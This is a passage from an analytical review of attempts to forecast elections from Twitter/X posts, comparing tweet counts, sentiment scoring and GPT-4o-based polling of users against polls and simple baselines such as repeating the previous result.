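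Beauchamp tested the model by training it on earlier polls, predicting later ones, and then moving the training period forward. *Predicting, Extrapolating and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter* (Beauchamp 2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that the tweets predicted short-term changes in the polls more accurately than past polls alone. This is better evidence for tweets than anything from the House races, because it compares them with recent polls and tests predictions of later ones.

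The gain was largest when opinion moved fast. *Want the most telling presidential polling data?* (O'Connell, 2016) reports that the method worked best during and just after the presidential debates, and that it detected the surge towards Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate, after the first one. It also got the final result right in all but two of the 24 states studied. Repeating the 2008 result would have done at least as well, since only Indiana and North Carolina changed sides between 2008 and 2012.

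*Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (2016) is a similar study of Clinton and Trump in the summer and autumn of 2016. It reports that the balance of users supporting each candidate predicted the New York Times polling average seven days ahead. The errors were 52% smaller than those from assuming that the polls would stay at their average for the training period, which ran from June to the start of September. This baseline is easy to beat when support shifts during a campaign. Comparing the predictions with the latest poll would have been a stricter test. In a similar test in 2010, the sentiment ratio predicted consumer confidence slightly less well than earlier surveys did.

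Models trained on polls cannot be more accurate than the polls except by luck. If every poll overstates Labour by three points, the words or counts that best match the polls will overstate Labour too. A forecaster can use such a model to infer that opinion in an unpolled state has probably moved in the past few days, but not to detect errors in the polls.

### Language models that poll X users

Language models make it possible to return to weighting with much better information about each user. This approach began with human readers. In *Converting the Twitter API into an Online Panel*, Cerina and Duch (2020) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the opinions of Twitter users during the 2020 American campaign, then weighted the results to match likely voters in each state.

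Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the reading and ran five polls of X users before the 2024 presidential election. Each poll had the following steps.

1. Cerina searched X for recent posts naming any of the candidates, and for posts on trending topics, in equal amounts. The second search was meant to reach people who seldom discuss politics. He used one query for all candidates, because a separate query for each would have found too many supporters of minor ones.
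2. He dropped accounts with no stated location, and the model removed organisations, automated accounts and people outside the United States.
3. The model estimated each user's sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote. The user stayed in the sample only if it still needed people of that type.
4. The model read the last 20 posts of users found through politics, or 40 for those found through trending topics, and chose the most likely 2024 vote. Cerina asked in four different ways and took the majority answer.
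5. A statistical model estimated support in every combination of traits and state, borrowing from similar groups where there were few users, and weighted these estimates by the size of each group.

The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have included the result. The final poll, with about 1,050 users, ran from 17 to 26 October 2024. It gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and predicted the winner correctly in 50 of 51 contests, missing only Nevada.

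The poll's estimates of the margin between the candidates had a typical error (root mean squared) of 7.3 points across the states and about 3 points in the seven swing states. Errors in a margin are about twice as large as errors in one candidate's share. On average, the poll leaned 2.6 points against Trump. Only 61% of the real margins fell inside its 90% uncertainty ranges, so the ranges were much too narrow. Compared on the same states, the poll's typical error was 1.1 points lower than that of the polling company YouGov and 2.2 points higher than that of AtlasIntel. These results are far better than those of earlier estimates from tweets.

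Besides posts, the polls relied heavily on the 2020 vote, which was used in the quotas, the statistical model and the weights. One of the four prompts also included past results from the user's state. Repeating the 2020 result would have been right in 45 of the 51 contests, and the poll was right in 50. Cerina's estimate was that the national margin had moved 2.5 points towards Trump since 2020. Adding 2.5 points to Trump's 2020 margin in every state also gives 50 correct calls, missing only Michigan. The posts may therefore have added little to the state calls beyond an estimate of the national swing, and that estimate was too low, since the actual swing was 5.9 points.

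Part of the shortfall may come from the model inferring people's 2020 votes from only their recent posts. The model is likely to classify someone who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 but now posts in favour of Trump as having voted for Trump in 2020. Weighting by past vote then gives such people the wrong weight. YouGov, whose respondents can report their own past votes, estimated a swing of 1.9 points, so other errors also affected estimates that year.

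The poll did worst with some of the groups that moved most. The table shows the change in the margin towards Trump since 2020. The last column uses the election result for all voters and an average of other polls for each group.

| Group | Cerina's poll | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Black | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Hispanic | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| Aged 18 to 25 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| College graduates | 3.5 | 13.5 |
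| Aged 65 or over | 0.0 | −3.0 |

The gap for the youngest voters is partly an artefact, since pollsters use different age brackets. For Hispanic voters, Cerina suspected that the model had relied on stereotypes and labelled right-leaning Hispanic users as white. Suppose that a sample has 100 Hispanic users, 50 of whom support Trump, and the model labels 30 of those 50 as white. Trump's support among the users still labelled Hispanic is then 20 out of 70, or 29%, instead of 50%. Weighting applies this 29% to all Hispanic voters, which distorts the vote estimate most in states such as Nevada and Arizona, where many voters are Hispanic.

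Cerina's estimates were too high for minor candidates, as tweet-based estimates had been for the Pirate Party in Germany. Using all five polls together, Cerina overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points and Cornel West by 3. Kennedy had dropped his campaign and endorsed Trump in August, after the model's training ended, but remained on the ballot in many states. Cerina also suggested that X attracts people who like to discuss alternatives to the main parties.

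Newer models may infer users' demographics more accurately. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 on 1,384 X accounts. Neither model judged age, gender or social class significantly more accurately for one political group (liberals, moderates or conservatives) than for another. This is reassuring because uneven errors would bias the weights. The study did not test ethnicity, the trait that caused problems in 2024. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) included ethnicity in its test of GPT-5, but checked the answers against only 120 hand-labelled profiles, too few to measure errors for each ethnic group.

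A control run that gave the model the same users' traits without their posts, then asked how they would vote, could show what the posts add. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) obtains vote choices in a similar way, from demographic profiles alone, and lists platform bias and the lack of demographic information as drawbacks of social media data. If a run without posts matched Cerina's state estimates, those estimates could be attributed to the model's general knowledge of American voters. The posts would have supplied the swing to Trump if the run missed it.

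## Whether the refinements improved the forecasts

Adding sentiment scores, including leaders' names and correcting for who tweets each made some estimates more accurate and others less. To test a refinement, researchers need to compare it, on the same election, with both a plain count and a forecast that uses no tweets. Few studies have made both comparisons.

### Six Senate races in 2010

Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello (2011), in *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, tested two published methods on six close American Senate races. The first counted mentions, as Tumasjan and colleagues had done in Germany. The second scored tweets with the lexicon from O'Connor's study and used the two-candidate formula, which credits an attack on one candidate to the other. For the January special election in Massachusetts, they had almost every tweet naming a candidate. For the five races decided that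 November, they had 13,019 such tweets, drawn from a random sample of all tweets in the last week of the campaign.

The table shows the winner's share of the votes for the two main candidates, so an estimate below 50% picked the loser.

| Race and winner | Votes | Tweet count | Sentiment | Error, count | Error, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, Brown | 52.4% | 46.1% | 53.5% | 6.3 | 1.1 |
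| Colorado, Bennet | 50.9% | 26.3% | 63.3% | 24.6 | 12.4 |
| Nevada, Reid | 53.1% | 51.2% | 48.4% | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| California, Boxer | 54.1% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Kentucky, Paul | 55.7% | 95.3% | 56.9% | 39.6 | 1.2 |
| Delaware, Coons | 58.6% | 32.1% | 38.8% | 26.5 | 19.8 |
| Average | | | | 17.1 | 7.6 |

The count picked the right winner in Kentucky despite an error of 39.6 points, because its estimate only had to fall on the right side of 50%. Rand Paul attracted about 16 times as many mentions per vote as his opponent, Jack Conway, and Paul won. In Delaware, Christine O'Donnell attracted only three times as many mentions per vote as Chris Coons, but she lost, so a much smaller distortion made the count pick the wrong winner.

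Sentiment scoring cut the average error by more than half. It also narrowly beat the baseline of repeating each state's previous result, whose error Gayo-Avello later put at 8.85 points. However, forecasting an exact tie in all six races would have given an average error of 4.1 points. That forecast would not have picked any winners, but it needs no tweets and was a sensible guess because the researchers had chosen close races. Professional polls typically miss by 2 to 3 points, according to Gayo-Avello and colleagues.

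The tie forecast also suggests why the lexicon did better than the count. An unreliable program pulls the two-candidate formula towards 50%, which helps in close races. Suppose that a program labels tweets at random, and that a fraction q of its positive and negative labels are positive, whichever candidate the tweet names. The formula then becomes

estimate = (1 − q) + (2q − 1) × mention share

If each tweet is randomly labelled positive or negative with equal probability (q = 0.5), the forecast is 50% for every candidate. In a sample of 2,259 Massachusetts tweets that Metaxas and colleagues labelled by hand, the lexicon marked 899 positive and 342 negative, so q was 0.72. Random labels in that proportion would reduce Paul's 95% share of the mentions to a forecast of 70%. If q was the same in every state, they would give an average error of 8.3 points over the six races and achieve more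 than nine tenths of the lexicon's improvement on the count.

Two other checks by Metaxas and colleagues support this reading. They ran the lexicon on 925 tweets from a smear campaign against Martha Coakley, the Massachusetts Democrat. It marked 369 positive and 344 negative, so the formula would have counted slightly more of these tweets for Coakley than for her opponent. They also compared users' inferred preferences with the voting records of the members of Congress those users followed. The correlation was −0.18, where −1 would have been perfect agreement.

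Each method picked three of the six winners, the most likely result of guessing by coin toss. Both were right in Kentucky and wrong in Delaware, and they disagreed on the other four races. Predicting that the party holding each seat would keep it would have been right in five races, since only Massachusetts changed hands. But six races are a small test, and a method that is right three times out of four would get three or fewer of them right about one time in six.

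### Counts, sentiment and past results in eight elections

In his 2013 review, Gayo-Avello compared estimates from tweets with the previous election's result for eight elections. The table gives his mean absolute errors in percentage points, with corrected rows for Ireland and the Netherlands.

| Election | Previous result | Counting mentions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2008, seven states | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
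| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | |
| US Senate, 2010, six races | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Ireland, corrected | 6.26 | 5.58 | 5.85 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | |
| Netherlands, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| Netherlands, corrected | 3.78 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| France, presidential run-off, 2012 | 4.70 | | 3.26 |
| France, legislative first round, 2012 | 4.68 | | 2.38 |

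The corrected Irish row gives the error of Bermingham and Smeaton's equation measured against the votes rather than the polls they fitted it to.

The 0.89 in the review's Dutch row comes from the control run by Tjong Kim Sang and Bos, which used no tweets. The corrected row gives the error of the actual tweet count of 16 February. The review also lists an error of 1.33 points, or 12 seats, for cleaned counts, but no estimate from that day's tweets came that close without polls. The Dutch baseline also looks too low, since repeating the 2007 Senate result would have been 34 seats off, or 3.78 points. The 2.00 in the sentiment column is correct, but that forecast used weights derived from polls. Sentiment weights without the polls gave an error of 22 seats, or 2.44 points.

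With these corrections, counting mentions predicted the vote better than the previous election's result did in Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, but worse in Singapore and both American tests. Gayo-Avello found the same split and thought the successes could be due to chance. In the next German election, in 2013, the count's error was about twice that of the baseline.

Forecasts based on sentiment beat the baseline in every election except the American one of 2008, but they did not always improve on the count of mentions. They did in the two American tests, where the count was furthest off, though a forecast of a tie in every state would have been more accurate in both. In 2008 that forecast would have had an error of 3.2 points, against 13.10 for sentiment. In the Netherlands, sentiment improved on the count only when the researchers added polls, and in Ireland it did not improve on the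 count even with polls. The French estimates are the most promising, but the table has no count for France, so we cannot tell from it how much of their accuracy came from reading the tweets.

### What the 2020 meta-analysis pooled

Skoric, Liu and Jaidka (2020) combined the results of 74 published studies in a meta-analysis, *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data*. They found that the accuracy of the forecasts varied widely and was on average lower than that of surveys.

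They grouped the methods by what each one measured. Sentiment methods used either a lexicon or machine learning, such as a classifier. "Structure" covered any measure of how users interact, from counts of mentions, likes and followers to measures of how central an account is in a network. The table shows each group's average MAE and average R², the share of the variation in results that the estimates explain.

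| Method | Number of MAEs | Average MAE in points | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon sentiment | 30 | 6.43 | 0.69 |
| Machine-learning sentiment | 74 | 3.64 | 0.41 |
| Structure | 103 | 5.04 | 0.62 |
| Lexicon sentiment and structure | 5 | 4.83 | 0.61 |
| Machine-learning sentiment and structure | 20 | 2.14 | 0.82 |

Lexicons had the worst average MAE, and machine learning combined with structure had the best. This matches the tests on individual tweets, where lexicons were hardly better than random labels. However, lexicons had a better average R² than machine learning. The two measures can rank methods differently because R², like a correlation, ignores whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. The averages also come from different sets of studies, since many papers reported only one measure.

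The 2.14 average for the best group is uncertain. Skoric and colleagues publish a standard deviation beside each average, but these numbers shrink as the number of estimates grows, which suggests that they are standard errors. If so, the true average for the best group could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.3 and 4.0 points, which includes the 3.64 for machine learning alone. Lexicons and machine learning differ by more than chance would easily explain. Even these margins are too narrow, because one paper could contribute several estimates from the same election.

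A larger problem is that the groups cover different elections. If researchers happened to use machine learning in contests with many small parties, it would have a lower MAE without being a better method. The averages also have no baseline, so they do not show whether an error of 3.64 points was better or worse than the error from repeating the previous election's result. Of the 232 errors, 69 are distances from opinion polls instead of votes.

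*Social Media and Electoral Predictions* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2019), an earlier version, left out the studies that only predicted polls. The average MAE across its 45 studies was 4.47 points. The main methods ranked in the same order, with an average MAE of 5.36 for lexicons, 3.73 for machine learning and 2.09 for machine learning with structure, though the last figure is based on eight estimates.

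### Tests on elections since 2020

Maruyama and Digiampietri (2026), in *From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts*, reviewed 80 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and found no evidence that forecasts from social media had overtaken polls. They repeat the meta-analysis's verdict but give its average error as 2.3 points. That figure matches the 2019 average for methods that combined content with structure, while the 2019 average for all methods was 4.47.

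Their review shows that the field's testing had improved little. Of the 80 studies, 21 compared their predictions with the result only in words or charts, without calculating an error. Where studies did report an accuracy, it sometimes measured how well a program classified tweets rather than how well it predicted the election. In one example, a program classified the sentiment of texts with 92.9% accuracy, while the forecast built on it picked the winner in 28 of 29 states. Maruyama and Digiampietri decided not to compare average errors across methods, because the differences could easily come from the elections and the data.

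They also describe a study by Qorib and Kim (2024), in which removing false messages raised accuracy from 74.51% to 86.27%. These figures match 38 and 44 of the 51 contests in an American presidential election (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.). If that is what the study measured, the cleaning helped considerably, but the forecast was still less accurate than the baseline of repeating each contest's previous outcome, which would have been right in at least 45 contests in each of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections.

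The review included studies that applied a method to a past election and did not classify them separately from forecasts published before the vote. Few such advance forecasts exist. The next table compares three, two of them from before 2020, with a simple baseline. For the House races, the baseline is that the incumbent party keeps each seat. For the others, it is the previous result.

| Forecast published before the vote | Measure | From tweets | Baseline |
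|---|---|---|---|
| Huberty, US House, 2012, Democratic seats | Winners picked | 85% | 90% |
| Huberty, US House, 2012, Republican seats | Winners picked | 90% | 91% |
| Burnap and colleagues, Britain, 2015 | MAE in points | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Burnap and colleagues, Britain, 2015 | Seat offset | 184 | 150 |
| Cerina, US presidential, 2024 | Contests called | 50 of 51 | 45 of 51 |

Only Cerina's forecast clearly beat its baseline. He published all five of his polls of X users on X and GitHub, which makes it hard to suspect him of adjusting the method to fit the result. His forecast also used more information besides tweets than the others did, including each user's inferred 2020 vote.

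*Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025) examines, after the fact, how well polls alone could predict the same election. It describes a statistical model fitted to the polls and results of 2016 and 2020, then applied to polls from the week before the 2024 vote. Two versions of the model picked the winner in all 44 states studied. Cerina missed one contest out of 51, but he made his forecast before the result was known.

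In *Predicting the winner of the US 2024 elections using trust analytics*, Budzynska and Gajewska (2024) measured how often people on social media described Kamala Harris and Donald Trump as trustworthy or untrustworthy. They predicted a Trump victory from the ratio of trust to distrust and its changes over time. The paper appeared in November 2024, the month of the election, so the prediction may not have come before the result. Even if it did, it would be weak evidence that the method works, because a random guess between two candidates is right half the time.

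### Choices made after the result

The Massachusetts race shows how much choices made after the result is known can improve an estimate. The table gives Scott Brown's estimated share under the two methods for different periods. His actual share was 52.4%.

| Tweets used | Counting mentions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Six days before the election | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| Election day | 50.1% | 55.8% |
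| Ten hours after the election | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| All of them | 53.3% | 59.0% |

Counting every tweet collected gives the right winner and an error of less than one point. Metaxas and colleagues noticed this, but then found that a third of Brown's mentions came in the ten hours after the election, when people were discussing his victory. Without those tweets and the ones from election day, the count for the remaining six days puts Coakley ahead. The sentiment estimate for the same six days was only 1.1 points off. They were wary of that result too, and rightly, given the other five races.

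At least one of the two methods picked the winner in every race except Delaware, so a researcher who chose the better method for each race after the election would have been right in five of the six. Each method alone was right in only three. In four of the races, the better method had an average error of 2.0 points, which is as good as a poll.

Unpublished failures have a similar effect even if every researcher is careful. Suppose six teams had each studied one of these races by counting tweets. Three would have picked the winner, and three would have had a failure that journals might not want. If only the successes appeared in print, the method would seem to be right every time. This is called the "file drawer" effect, because the failures stay in researchers' files. Gayo-Avello argues that it also makes negative results harder to publish later, because critics of an accepted finding have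 to meet a higher standard of proof.

Lui, Metaxas and Mustafaraj grouped American congressional races by how contested they were and checked how often the candidate with more Google searches won. In one group, that candidate won 81% of the races in 2008 but 34% in 2010, so a study of the 2008 election alone could have made the method look promising.

In his 2012 survey, Gayo-Avello advised anyone with a method to try it on the next election. Metaxas and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, that researchers should publish their method before the vote, including how and when they will collect the tweets, how they will clean them, which calculations and settings they will use, and how they will interpret the output. The election result then cannot influence the estimate.

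A study done after an election can still be a fair test of a method that was not designed for that election, if the researcher does not change the method. Metaxas and colleagues defended their own work this way. They repeated methods that others had reported as successful and did not get the same results. They had to supply a formula for vote shares because the lexicon method had none, but they fixed one formula for all six races, so they could not adjust it to each result.

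The meta-analysis averages published studies, so it cannot remove these biases. New forecasts would probably have larger errors than the averages it reports, but how much larger is unknown because nobody has counted the unpublished failures.

### Tweets as a complement to polls

Tumasjan and colleagues replied to their critics that tweets should complement polls, not replace them. Most of the evidence above does not address this reply, because an estimate from tweets can be worse than a poll and still contain information the poll lacks. Skoric and colleagues suggest that an unrepresentative group of users may show where public opinion is heading, because politically active people form their opinions earlier than others and influence them. People who post unprompted may also be less inclined than survey respondents to give the answer they think is expected.

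Adding tweets to polls did not improve forecasts of the 2011 Dutch election or the 2015 British election. The results are better for predicting the next polls, as in Beauchamp's model of American state polls. Gayo-Avello describes a model by Lampos, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Cohn (2013) that also outperformed forecasts made from polls alone. It combined the words of tweets with information about who wrote them.

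Brito, Silva Filho and Adeodato (2023), in *Stop trying to predict elections only with twitter*, urge researchers to use data from sources besides Twitter. Maruyama and Digiampietri found that only 21 of their 80 studies combined different types of data, and that the proportion had not grown over the period.

Tweets would be most valuable where there are no polls. Singapore bans polls before elections, and Skoric, Poor and colleagues counted tweets by 13,000 politically engaged users there in 2011. They concluded that the count gave a reasonable picture of the national result but failed at the local level. Its national error was 5.23 points, while predicting a repeat of the previous election's result would have had an error of 3.36 points.
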